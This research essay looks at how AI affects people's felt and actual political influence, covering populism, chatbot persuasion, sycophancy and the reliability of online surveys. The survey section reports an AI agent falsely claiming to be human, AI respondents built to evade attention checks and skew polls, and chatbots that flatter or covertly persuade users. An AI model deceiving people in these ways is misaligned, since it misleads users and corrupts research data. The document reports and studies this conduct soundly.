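People with unstable lives reported the largest gains. One woman with several jobs, who had lost a parent and drifted away from her friends, called her chatbot her "advisor" and "big sister". People who already felt secure and in charge of their lives sometimes reported no gain. People who doubted themselves could end up worse off. One kept revising work emails with a chatbot, then blamed herself for the wasted time.

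Many also worried about losing abilities. One man had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum and was afraid of "getting dumb". Under Sharma's definition, losing this skill would be disempowerment only if he needed it to understand his situation or act on his values.

### Are the gains real?

Some of the gains are probably real. A man photographed a broken door, learned the name of the part he needed, and fixed the door. A father in Singapore learned enough about autism to question the specialists treating his son, and said he no longer felt "out of control". Ignoring errors can also be sensible, because a tool that fails one time in ten may still save hours of work. A salesman in the study said a small chance of a wrong answer is "worth the risk" when little depends on it.

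The evidence so far is only what users reported about themselves. A woman in Singapore credited AI with her faster career and higher pay, but she can't know whether she would have risen just as fast without it. Researchers could test such claims by giving a chatbot to a randomly chosen group of workers and comparing their pay and promotions with those of colleagues who had to wait for one. They could also take the chatbot away for a week to see which skills remained.

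Even that comparison would miss gains that disappear once everyone has them. Suppose 100 equally good applicants want one job, and using a chatbot doubles an applicant's chances relative to each rival who doesn't use one. The first person to use it raises her chance from 1% to about 2%. Once all 100 use it, her chance is back to 1%, but if she alone stopped, it would fall to about 0.5%. She is right that the chatbot helps her, even though she is no more likely to get the job than before anyone had one.

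## Does feeling powerless lead to populist voting?

People who feel powerless are somewhat more likely to favour populist parties, but it isn't clear that feeling powerless is the cause. Some people who feel powerless stop voting instead, and people who are confident in their own political ability can also be more populist. In Western Europe, people more exposed to industrial robots have been more likely to vote for the radical right, but the evidence is mixed on whether exposure to AI has the same effect.

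Political scientists usually define *populism* as the view that politics is a struggle between a pure people and a corrupt elite, and that it should carry out the people's will. Parties combine this view with other ideas, such as hostility to immigration on the radical right and hostility to capitalism on the radical left.

### The proposed chain

Suppose a machine operator loses his job when his factory installs robots, and concludes that nobody in power cares about people like him. He then either gets angry and votes for a populist party, or loses interest and doesn't vote. Nguyen's *Left Behind by Austerity?* describes "left behind" voters in much this way, but notes that researchers know surprisingly little about how personal disadvantage affects external efficacy, the belief that government responds to people like oneself.

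Each link in this chain needs its own evidence.

| Link | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| **Loss makes people feel powerless** | A comparison between people who suffered a loss for reasons unrelated to their politics and similar people who didn't |
| **Feeling powerless makes people angry or withdrawn** | Surveys of the same people over time, or experiments that change how powerless they feel |
| **Anger leads to a populist vote, withdrawal to abstention** | Data on turnout as well as on party preference |

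Showing that job losses increase populist voting doesn't show that powerlessness is the reason. The part of the effect that passes through powerlessness is

indirect effect = *a* × *b*

where *a* is how much the loss adds to felt powerlessness, and *b* is how much each point of powerlessness adds to the chance of a populist vote when the loss stays the same. Suppose losing a job adds 1.5 points of powerlessness on a ten-point scale, and each point adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of a populist vote. Powerlessness then accounts for 0.6 points. If job loss adds three points in total, the other 2.4 must come from something else, such as a wish for protection from foreign competition. (These numbers are invented.) Researchers find *b* harder to estimate than *a*, because they can study factory closures but rarely find an event that changes only how powerful people feel.

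### Control over life and party appeal

*Lacking control* (Heinisch and Jansesberger, 2022) used the 2017 European Values Study, which asks the World Values Survey's question about freedom of choice and control over one's life. The paper compared people who found a radical populist party most appealing with people who preferred a mainstream party, adjusting for age, sex, education, economic position and views on immigration.

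Among 11,910 people in eight countries, each point lower on the control scale was associated with about 12% higher odds of preferring the radical right. For the radical left, the odds were about 5% higher per point, among 5,294 people in four countries. If someone who rates her control at 8 has a 10% chance of preferring the radical right, a similar person who rates it at 3 has a chance of about 16%. For the radical left, the corresponding chances would be 10% and about 13%.

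Heinisch and Jansesberger also found that lack of control increased the probability of preferring the radical right, with the largest increase among people with negative views of immigration. They read this as a sign that the two feelings reinforce each other. But a plot of probabilities can show this pattern even without reinforcement. Doubling the odds raises a 2% chance to about 4% and a 20% chance to about 33%, so the same influence will look stronger among people who already lean towards a party.

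Respondents took the survey only once, and the analysis didn't adjust for income or political trust, either of which might explain part of the link. The question also concerns control over life, not political efficacy.

### Anger needs some confidence

*It's the emotions, Stupid!* (Magni, 2017) links support for populist parties to low political efficacy and anger about the economic crisis. *Can Anger Demobilize?*, a 2015 conference paper by Magni, explains the argument using a nine-wave British panel survey from 2005 to 2010. Psychologists had generally found that anger makes people act, but Magni argues that anger about the financial crisis was different because people blamed the whole political and economic system, which they couldn't punish by voting out one government.

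According to Magni, the effect of this anger depended on efficacy, which the paper defines as a person's perceived political influence and resources. Anger reduced both participation and attention to politics among roughly the half of the population with the lowest efficacy, but increased participation among the quarter with the highest. It also raised support for anti-establishment parties, including among people it had made less likely to vote. Election results may therefore understate how much people with the lowest efficacy sympathise with these parties.

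Rico, Guinjoan Cesena and Anduiza (2020) found in *Empowered and Enraged* that internal efficacy, the belief that one understands politics well, makes people more populist. People with this belief are more critical of politicians and more inclined to think that ordinary citizens could do better. Internal efficacy also made people angrier, which increased populism by a smaller amount. The evidence came from surveys in several European countries and an experiment. The experimental treatment was a quiz on economics and finance, with questions such as the minimum amount that someone who borrows €100 can legally be required to repay.

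These results fit together if higher internal efficacy makes people more likely to vote populist and higher external efficacy makes them less likely to. For example, a shop steward who follows every budget and thinks ministers never listen has a reason to be angry and enough confidence to think that people like her should be in charge. Her colleague also thinks ministers never listen but finds politics baffling, so he may just stop following the news.

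*Populist Attitudes, Political Trust, and External Political Efficacy* (Geurkink, Zaslove and colleagues, 2020) found in Dutch data from 2018 that these are three separate attitudes. If populist attitudes were only low trust and low external efficacy, saying that powerlessness causes populism would be close to saying that it causes itself. Someone who agrees that politicians don't care about people like her would still probably agree with many populist statements about elites. But a London School of Economics blog post (2019) argues that populism is more than a feeling against the establishment. People can believe that politicians ignore them without believing that the people are good or share a single will.

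### Robots and the radical right

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, made one of the most careful attempts to isolate the effect of automation on votes. They studied 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. A person's current job is a poor measure of exposure to robots, because a car worker who lost his job to one and now cleans a restaurant would appear safe from automation. Anelli and colleagues therefore estimated what job each person would probably have had in the early 1990s, given their age, sex, education and region:

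exposure = growth in robots × Σ (probability of each occupation × its risk of automation)

Take a man with little schooling in a car-making region. Going by the old pattern, he has a 40% chance of working on an assembly line, with an automation risk of 0.9, and a 60% chance of working as a caretaker, with a risk of 0.5. His vulnerability is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. If his country's stock of robots grew by 20% in the two years before an election, his exposure is 0.2 × 0.66, or about 0.13. (These figures are also invented.)

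Firms buy more robots in good times, when voters may prefer mainstream parties, so a simple comparison could understate the effect of robots on radical-right voting. Anelli and colleagues therefore predicted each country's use of robots from their use in other European countries, which domestic politics is unlikely to influence. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots raised a person's chance of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points. The effect was 1.3 points when they rated occupations by how much workers themselves expected technology to destroy jobs.

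The individual exposure score is built from age, sex and education, and the main estimates don't adjust for these separately. Less educated men may favour the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots, and the prediction from other countries doesn't solve this problem because it uses the same personal traits. Adjusting for social class, basic values and views on gay rights reduced the larger estimate by about a quarter. A comparison between regions avoids the problem by adjusting for age, sex and education, and the estimated effect is still about 1.4 points.

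Anelli and colleagues also found that people with more exposure had lower political efficacy, were less satisfied with government and democracy, and were more often anxious. But the paper treats these differences only as possible explanations for the votes, and doesn't test how much of the effect on voting comes from lower efficacy.

Anelli and colleagues call their efficacy measure "self-efficacy", which suggests that it is closer to internal than external efficacy. If Rico and colleagues are right that internal efficacy makes people *more* populist, a fall in it should make them less populist, and robots would have to increase radical-right voting in some other way. The two findings can both be true, since people can vote for a radical-right party because of its immigration policy without holding populist attitudes.

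### Exposure to AI

Robots mostly replaced manual workers, whereas AI can also do office work and often helps the people who use it. Studies of AI exposure and voting have conflicting results. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* found more support for the radical right among people in exposed occupations in 26 European countries. It attributes the link to falling political trust and to people wrongly blaming migration. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that people in exposed occupations in Western Europe were less likely to support the populist right and more likely to support the mainstream right, perhaps because they expected AI to raise their pay.

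The disagreement may come partly from how exposure is defined. *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution* separately measured how far AI can do a job's tasks and how far it complements the worker. Support for right-wing populists was lower where both were high. An architect who uses AI to test designs may be as exposed as a translator whose clients now use AI instead, but the two have little reason to vote the same way.

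In the United States, AI hiring seems to have helped the Democrats. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) compared counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections by their number of AI vacancies per unemployed person. An increase of one standard deviation in this ratio raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 percentage points. They think moderates rewarded the party in office for a stronger local economy, and that new jobs attracted educated workers who lean left. The first effect might have favoured Republicans if a Republican had been president in 2024. The study also covers an early hiring boom, so it is weak evidence of how people would vote if AI took their jobs.

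*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India about whether they expected AI to replace them at work. Google DeepMind supported the survey. Workers who thought AI was likely to replace them were no more likely than others to intend to vote for a right-wing or populist party. This held whether they worked mainly for money, purpose, companionship or status.

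But not all workers who expect AI to replace their job fear it. Among those in the survey who expected this and valued work mainly for non-monetary reasons, about half thought AI would *improve* the availability of work in their industry. In Britain, people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to see the political and economic system as "rigged", which is close to low external efficacy. Jacobs stresses that the direction of causation is unknown, since people who already think the system is rigged may expect the worst from AI.

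Experiments offer better evidence about the direction of causation. *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, a University of Vienna press release, describes experiments in the United States and Britain in which people told that AI replaces jobs expressed less trust in democratic institutions. The experiments support a causal effect on trust, but that effect might fade before an election or not change how people vote.

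### Immigration, culture and what parties offer

Many researchers attribute radical-right voting mainly to opposition to immigration or to anxiety about cultural change. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, found that the effect of robots on radical-right support remained after adjusting for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, threats to social status and globalisation. These adjustments may hide part of the effect, because losing work to a robot could make someone more hostile to immigrants. In an experiment that the 2019 paper describes, participants proposed laying off more immigrant workers when the layoffs were due to automation than when they were due to a general restructuring.

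Gallego and Kurer (2022) suggest, in a review of this research, that voters may blame the wrong cause for economic change. A bookkeeper who loses work to software can't easily see who decided to adopt it, but she hears about immigration every day, and parties can encourage her to connect immigration to her lost work.

What parties offer also affects whether a discontented voter turns right or left. In the 2019 study, left-wing parties did not gain from exposure to robots, although it might have been expected to increase demand for redistribution. Stanig suggested in an interview with PsyPost that weaker trade unions were part of the reason.

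The radical right has so far campaigned little against AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Like the mainstream right, radical-right parties mostly presented AI as an opportunity for workers and the economy, while the radical left most consistently supported restricting it. People who blame AI for losing their jobs would therefore hear their complaint more often from the radical left, so those who vote for the radical right are probably responding to something else it says.

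### Learning to feel powerless

Populist politicians may also make their supporters feel powerless by telling them that a corrupt elite ignores them. When people are surveyed only once, researchers can't distinguish this effect from people who already feel powerless choosing populists. In an experiment in France, Germany and the United States, Paul Marx found that populist rhetoric against elites influenced people's emotions about economic problems. He measured emotions rather than efficacy, so his results only partly support this explanation.

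Panel surveys could help separate the two explanations. If powerlessness leads to populism, people who later switch to a populist party should have had low external efficacy before they paid the party any attention. If the party taught them to feel powerless, their efficacy should fall after they begin to follow it. Both could happen to the same voter, if a mild feeling of powerlessness draws him to a party whose speeches then strengthen that feeling.

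A party's rhetoric can also be accurate, in which case its supporters would feel less influential because they understood their position better.

### After populists win

If populist voters feel unheard, a victory for their party should make them feel more influential. In 2019 Haugsgjerd reported that supporters of Norway's right-wing populist Progress Party became more satisfied with democracy after it entered government in 2013. Satisfaction with democracy is different from efficacy, though, and supporters of non-populist parties also feel better represented after their party wins.

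A victory could raise a national efficacy index without giving the public any more influence. Suppose 40% of adults support a populist party that wins an election. Their average score rises by 20 points, while everyone else's falls by 5. The national average then rises by

0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 5 = 5 points

An analyst who saw only the average might conclude that government had begun to listen to people again.

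Far more Republicans felt that their side was winning after Trump returned to office, so researchers will need to split the next American efficacy figures by how people voted. Votes reported at the time are preferable, because some people later claim to have backed the winning side. A rise among both parties' voters that lasted after the Republicans lost power would be better evidence of a real recovery.

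People could feel they have more political influence while actually having less. A government that claims to speak for the people might take control of the electoral commission or shut down critical newspapers. Its supporters could feel heard for the first time in years, although they would find it harder to remove the government if they changed their minds.

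## Could AI change the answers without changing people's influence?

AI could change how much control people say they have, without changing how much they actually have, by altering their beliefs or expectations. In one experiment, just reading a short text about the risks of AI in government made British adults much more likely to feel a loss of control. Chatbots can shift political opinions in a single conversation, but no experiment appears to have tested whether using them changes answers to the standard efficacy questions.

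### A simple model

Someone who reports how much control she has is probably comparing it with what she thinks is normal or enough. A simple version of this is

reported control = (actual control + error) − expected control

where the error is how far she overestimates her control, or underestimates it if the number is negative. The numbers below are invented.

| | Actual | Error | Expected | Reported |
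|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At first** | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| **Control and expectations both fall** | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| **She comes to overestimate her control** | 8 | +2 | 3 | 7 |
| **Alarm makes her underestimate it** | 8 | −2 | 3 | 3 |

In the second row she has lost two points of control, but she also expects two points less, so her answer stays the same. In the last two rows her answer changes although her control doesn't.

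People probably don't adjust their expectations this completely or rely on them this heavily. If expected control counted for only half as much as actual control, a two-point fall in both would lower her answer by one point, so a survey would show half of the loss.

Expectations can also rise. Alkire quotes Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery, as saying that learning to read tormented him with "a sense of my wretched condition". He had gained an ability but felt less free because he now knew what freedom could be.

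### Sour grapes

A shrunken idea of "enough say" is an example of an adaptive preference, which the philosopher Jon Elster discussed in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguishes the fox, who doesn't choose to stop wanting the grapes, from a Stoic who deliberately trains herself to want less. Amartya Sen was concerned about people who have been poor or oppressed for so long that they are content with very little. If researchers judged these people's lives by how satisfied they were, the people would seem to need no help.

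Suppose a city replaces its housing officers with a chatbot that can't change any decision. At first a tenant is furious that he can't reach anyone with authority. Five years later he no longer expects to, and he answers on a survey that he has "some" say over his housing.

Critics object that this idea lets outsiders overrule what people say about their own lives. If a researcher treats contentment as a symptom of oppression, nothing a contented person says can prove the researcher wrong. Outsiders can also easily misjudge people. Alkire imagines two farmers with the same land and tools. One would like to play the guitar in the city but stays because of his ageing parents, while the other loves farming and hopes to die on the land. A visitor who assumed nobody would freely choose such a life would be wrong about the second.

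The objection is a good reason to require separate evidence of adaptation, such as signs that a person's expectations fell after she lost some control, or that she changes her mind when she gets a real choice. Alkire also suggests measuring whether people can act on what they themselves value separately from whether they can do things that others assume they have reason to value, such as voting or getting legal help. A researcher could then report that the tenant is content and that he can't appeal, without claiming that his contentment is false.

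### Persuasion about whether institutions listen

A chatbot could persuade people that government listens to them, or that it doesn't. Chatbots can change people's views on other political questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 issues, for nine minutes on average. One version of GPT-4o moved people's agreement with a political statement by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

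*AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American think tank AEI, describes an experiment in which likely Trump voters talked to a pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes. They moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Distrusting AI doesn't protect people much from being persuaded by it. *Just the Facts* (2026) pooled three experiments in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories, and found that belief in the theories fell by 10.7 points even among people with low trust in AI.

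In these experiments, people discussed a topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

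| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Shift in attitudes** | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| **Shift on paying everyone $1,500 a month** | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it happen, even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage talk about the economy. People who saw more of its arguments were no more persuaded. Users also noticed that it seemed biased and became less willing to recommend it.

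If scores on the American index of external efficacy have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.034 standard deviations would be just under one point, about as much as the index has fallen in an average year since 2000. An effect of 0.36 standard deviations would be nine points. Beliefs about whether government listens might be easier to change than views on basic income, because the subject comes up whenever someone asks a chatbot for help with a benefits office or a council. Persuasion can also make beliefs more accurate. For example, a claimant who learns from a chatbot that many appeals succeed may correctly feel more influential.

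Writing assistants can influence people without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Those who used an assistant that favoured one side wrote posts that leaned towards that side, and so did their own opinions in a survey straight afterwards. The study can't show whether the shift lasted. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but that the assistant's suggestions shaped which ideas they considered. Someone who uses such an assistant to write about her council might agree with every suggested example of the council's failures and never think of its successes.

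### Flattery and confidence

Chatbots often tell people that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested AI models on accounts of behaviour that human readers had not endorsed, and on average the models endorsed the behaviour in 51% of cases. Earlier studies cited in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that such flattery makes people more confident. Someone who keeps hearing that she understands the tax debate well may become more likely to agree that she is well qualified to take part in politics. Flattery is therefore more likely to raise internal efficacy than external efficacy. Users may not object, since Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked misleading them.

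A longer experiment found little sign of inflated confidence. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, randomly assigning them to discuss personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with no chatbot. People given the flattering chatbot rated themselves no more favourably against the average person than people given the neutral one.

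But they were less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although they spent just as much time with other people. They had come to feel nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, and this accounted statistically for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues think flattering AI can raise the standards by which people judge their relationships. This is the closest evidence so far that AI can shift people's standards, though the study didn't measure standards directly, and conversations with other people may themselves have gone worse. If the same thing happened with government, people used to an always attentive chatbot might find officials less responsive and feel they had less influence, even if officials' behavior hadn't changed.

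Two other trials measured self-efficacy, or people's belief in their own abilities. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice every day for five days. Self-efficacy did not differ between people whose chatbot had information about them and those whose chatbot did not, but every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show the effect of using one. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) did include a control group and found no significant change in academic self-efficacy, though people used its app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week.

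Greater confidence can also be justified by learning. According to *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people in Britain learned about as much from chatbots as from searching the web. Surveys could include a short knowledge quiz alongside the questions on internal efficacy. If confidence rose but quiz scores didn't, flattery would be a more likely explanation than learning.

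### Easier participation, same decisions

AI can help a resident object to a planning application in ten minutes instead of an evening. She may feel more influential, but if all her neighbours use AI to object too, the planners may take no more notice of her than before.

The petition website Change.org provides a rare test of whether AI help gets results. In 2023 it introduced a tool that drafts petitions, which reached the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) collected 1.5 million petitions and compared the changes in the first three countries with those in Australia. With the tool, the typical petition grew by about 54 words, or 49%, and petitions became more alike. Independent raters found them better written and more persuasive.

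But people didn't participate more, and petitions didn't attract more support. The share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, though this could be chance. Comments and signatures don't measure whether a petition changed a decision, but a petition with no signatures is unlikely to change one. Corpus and colleagues used the website's records, which don't show whether the tool made people *feel* more influential.

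AI can also make officials seem more attentive. In *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, Zhang and Nie (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite real replies from Chinese local governments to be clearer, politer and more empathetic. They showed 220 citizens a mixture of original and rewritten replies. Rewriting raised the feeling of being heard by 0.24 points and trust in government by 0.27 points on five-point scales. The citizens were judging replies to other people's messages. GPT-4o could also add reassurance about the steps officials were taking, so some readers may have thought the government was doing more.

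Group discussions raise a similar problem. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a study in which people in AI-mediated discussions usually felt they had influenced the outcome, but that outcome was a group statement that a government could ignore. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join discussions that used AI.

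### Alarm about AI

The largest effect on a question about control came from reading about AI rather than using it. For *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave 1,198 British adults short texts about how government handles taxes, welfare or bail. After each text, people rated statements such as "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control".

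| What the text described | Trust in government | Sense of losing control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Human officials do the work** | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| **AI does routine work and brings benefits** | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| **The same, with a warning about dependence on AI** | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

After reading the text about human officials, 45% of people scored above the midpoint on perceived loss of control, compared with 82% after reading the warning. Their actual control was the same whichever text they read. Texts warning that people couldn't understand or challenge AI's decisions had similar effects.

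Wuttke and colleagues asked their questions immediately after each text, so the effect may have faded within days. Readers could also reasonably feel less control after reading that government might become unable to work without AI. Their answers would be mistaken only if the warning was false or described something that hadn't happened yet. Still, if a few paragraphs can lower people's sense of control, a year of alarming news could do the same to people who have lost none.

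The text about AI's benefits raised readers' trust and lowered their sense of control. That would be the most worrying combination to find in a national survey, but it wouldn't prove that people had lost any influence, because a description of AI in government can produce it on its own.

### Efficacy as an outcome

The large experiments on chatbot persuasion measured opinions on policies, candidates or factual claims. Only a few experiments have measured anything close to people's sense of their own influence.

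| Study | What people did | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuttke and colleagues | Read about AI in government | Sense of losing control | Rose by up to 1.3 points out of 7 |
| Zhang and Nie | Read replies that AI had rewritten | Feeling of being heard | Rose by 0.24 points out of 5 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Asked a chatbot for advice | Self-efficacy | No difference between chatbots |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Used a mental-health app | Academic self-efficacy | No significant change |

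None of these studies gave people a chatbot and then asked whether they have a say in what government does. Some studies include political efficacy, but as a trait that might affect how people respond to AI. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), for example, people with moderately low political self-efficacy were more likely than those with the highest to say that a voting-advice chatbot had taught them something.

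### Older media

The older videomalaise dispute was about whether television lowers efficacy. Some newer media have had larger effects, at least on opinions, than covert chatbot persuasion. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 during the 2024 election. Some earned money for correctly answering quizzes about five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Over five months, following the creators shifted political attitudes and donations by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but did not make people more likely to vote or protest.

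Velez and colleagues compare the effect of their covert chatbot with the small effect of campaign advertisements on how people see candidates. They also point out that experiments have found more persuasion than occurs in real life, a problem researchers were already discussing in the 1950s.

Researchers could see what television told people by watching the same broadcasts as everyone else. Chatbot conversations are harder to study because they are private and differ from one user to the next. Researchers could instead ask the main chatbots the same questions every month, such as whether it is worth writing to a member of parliament, and record how the answers change.

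### Designs that could detect the problem

*Repeated vignettes* can detect shifting standards. If people apply the same standard to an invented character as to themselves, their expectations cancel out when researchers subtract one rating from the other:

(actual + error − expected) − (character's control − expected) = actual + error − character's control

Suppose the character has 4 points of control. The woman whose control and expectations both fell by two would first rate herself 5 and the character 1. Later she would still rate herself 5, but she would rate the character 3. The gap would shrink from 4 to 2, revealing the two points she lost. The ratings that Grol-Prokopczyk collected in the United States could serve as a baseline. However, vignettes can't detect a false belief about one's own influence, because that error doesn't cancel out when the two ratings are compared.

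Researchers could test whether using AI changes people's answers by asking everyone in a panel the standard efficacy questions, giving a random half a chatbot for several months, and then asking again. Giving someone a chatbot won't change how government treats people like them, so any difference in external efficacy between the groups would come from beliefs or expectations.

Such a study would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people, or roughly 390 for an effect of 0.2 and 13,600 for one of 0.034. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce the larger number to about 4,900 if their first and second answers had a correlation of 0.8. Researchers would also have to make sure that people, not programs, were filling in the survey. Even then, a panel couldn't detect a change in expectations that spread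 to everyone, including people without a chatbot.

*Records* show what happened when people tried to use their influence. Researchers could compare felt influence with how often planning objections change a decision, or how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendation after a complaint. But records can also mislead if people stop trying. Suppose a benefits office refuses 1,000 claims, 100 people appeal and 30 win, a success rate of 30%. The office then makes appeals harder, and after another 1,000 refusals only 50 people appeal and 28 win. The success rate rises to 56%, even though fewer people won. Researchers can avoid this mistake by counting successful appeals per 1,000 refusals, which fall from 30 to 28.

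## Are machines answering the surveys?

Machines are answering some online surveys, but researchers disagree about how often. One large comparison in 2026 found AI agents in 1% or less of responses on nine of ten platforms. In another study, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests for AI, depending on the platform. Surveys that let people sign themselves up are the most at risk, while those that choose people at random or interview them in person are much safer.

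### Help, delegation and infiltration

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, separate three problems that people often lump together as "AI contamination".

- **Chatbot help:** a person takes the survey but asks a chatbot for help, usually with questions that need a written answer.
- **Delegation:** a person gives the survey link to an *agent*, an AI program that can use a web browser by itself, and lets it fill in the answers.
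- **Infiltration:** agents hold accounts on a managed panel and take one survey after another without any human involvement.

The blog post *Who Answered This Survey?* describes a hypothetical store manager who starts a $2.50 survey, reaches a question that needs a written answer, and hands the rest to his browser's agent. He is a real person with a real account, so he would pass an identity check. The damage is limited to one person's answers, whereas a bot farm adds hundreds of fake respondents.

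By early 2025, people could already have an AI agent take surveys for them. In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's agent Operator take a survey 100 times. It could handle all the most common types of question. When asked directly, it answered every time that it was human, although nobody had told it to. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, however, Xu and Malkin (2026) found that agents from Claude, Gemini and Perplexity often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys meant for people.

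### Westwood's artificial respondent

Much of the alarm about AI infiltrating surveys comes from *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025). Westwood gave an AI respondent 20 standard attention checks, questions meant to catch bots and careless people, 300 times each. It passed 99.8% of the 6,000 trials. Its answers were also consistent with each other. For example, a persona with a higher income reported a higher rent. When Westwood told it to favour the Republicans, the share of its answers backing a Republican for president in 2028 rose from 38% to 97%.

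Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. So few were needed because the race was close. In a poll of 1,600 people, a candidate who leads by one point has only 16 more supporters than the rival, so 17 fake answers would reverse the order.

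Seventeen dishonest people could do the same, but AI makes it much cheaper. Westwood estimates that a machine can complete a survey for about five cents, while a typical survey pays $1.50, so people have a financial reason to send in machines even if they have no political motive.

AI respondents could also distort experiments. Westwood's AI respondent guessed the purpose of a well-known experiment on support for military strikes in more than 84% of trials, and the effect in its answers was 22 points larger than in the original study with people. Careless respondents add random noise, which tends to hide an effect, whereas AI respondents could make one look stronger. An online experiment on whether alarming news lowers people's sense of control could therefore overstate the effect.

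Westwood used o4-mini, a model from 2025. Newer models are much more capable, so a similar AI respondent would probably do even better now. But Westwood didn't test the AI respondent in a real panel, where it would have needed an account and an invitation, and doesn't claim that machines dominate online surveys.

### How many agents are there?

Rothschild and colleagues argue that passing a survey's checks once is much easier than staying in a panel, where the company can compare an account's behaviour across many surveys. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code. This is only partly fair, because Westwood published the code that generates the answers and held back only the scripts that enter them into a survey, to prevent misuse. Rothschild used to advise Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, and one of his four co-authors, Andrew Gordon, works there. *PNAS*,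 the journal that published Westwood's study, rejected their reply in May 2026.

In their reply, Rothschild and colleagues also criticize a 2026 article by Westwood and Samuel Frederick, which presents evidence that AI contamination is "real and substantial". They say its rates are for presumed chatbot help, and are probably too high because Westwood and Frederick don't seem to have used known methods of discouraging it. They add that the article doesn't include the questionnaire or explain how participants were selected. If their description is right, the article is evidence that people use chatbots, but not that agents have infiltrated panels.

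*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study led by Gordon, looked for AI agents directly among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected them in 11–16% of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, and in 1% or less everywhere else. The detected responses were mostly poor, like those of the simple scripted bots that have troubled online surveys for years. Inattentive or dishonest people did several times more damage to the data than agents or respondents' use of chatbots.

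Prolific paid for this study and built the detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Westwood declined an invitation to take part and objects that outsiders can't check the results because Prolific hasn't shared the tool. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But the 125 came from only five AI systems, so the trial doesn't show that the detector would catch an agent built to avoid it. Any agent it missed would be counted as a person, and probably as a good respondent, since the chatbots that Gordon's team tested beat people on nearly every measure of quality.

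A second study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found more cause for concern. It used its own tests on seven platforms, and between 6% and 41% of participants failed them. Of the people the researchers tested in person, 2.4% also failed. If people fail equally often online, machines would account for roughly 4% to 40% of participants. The true figures could be lower, because people may pay less attention at home than with a researcher in the room.

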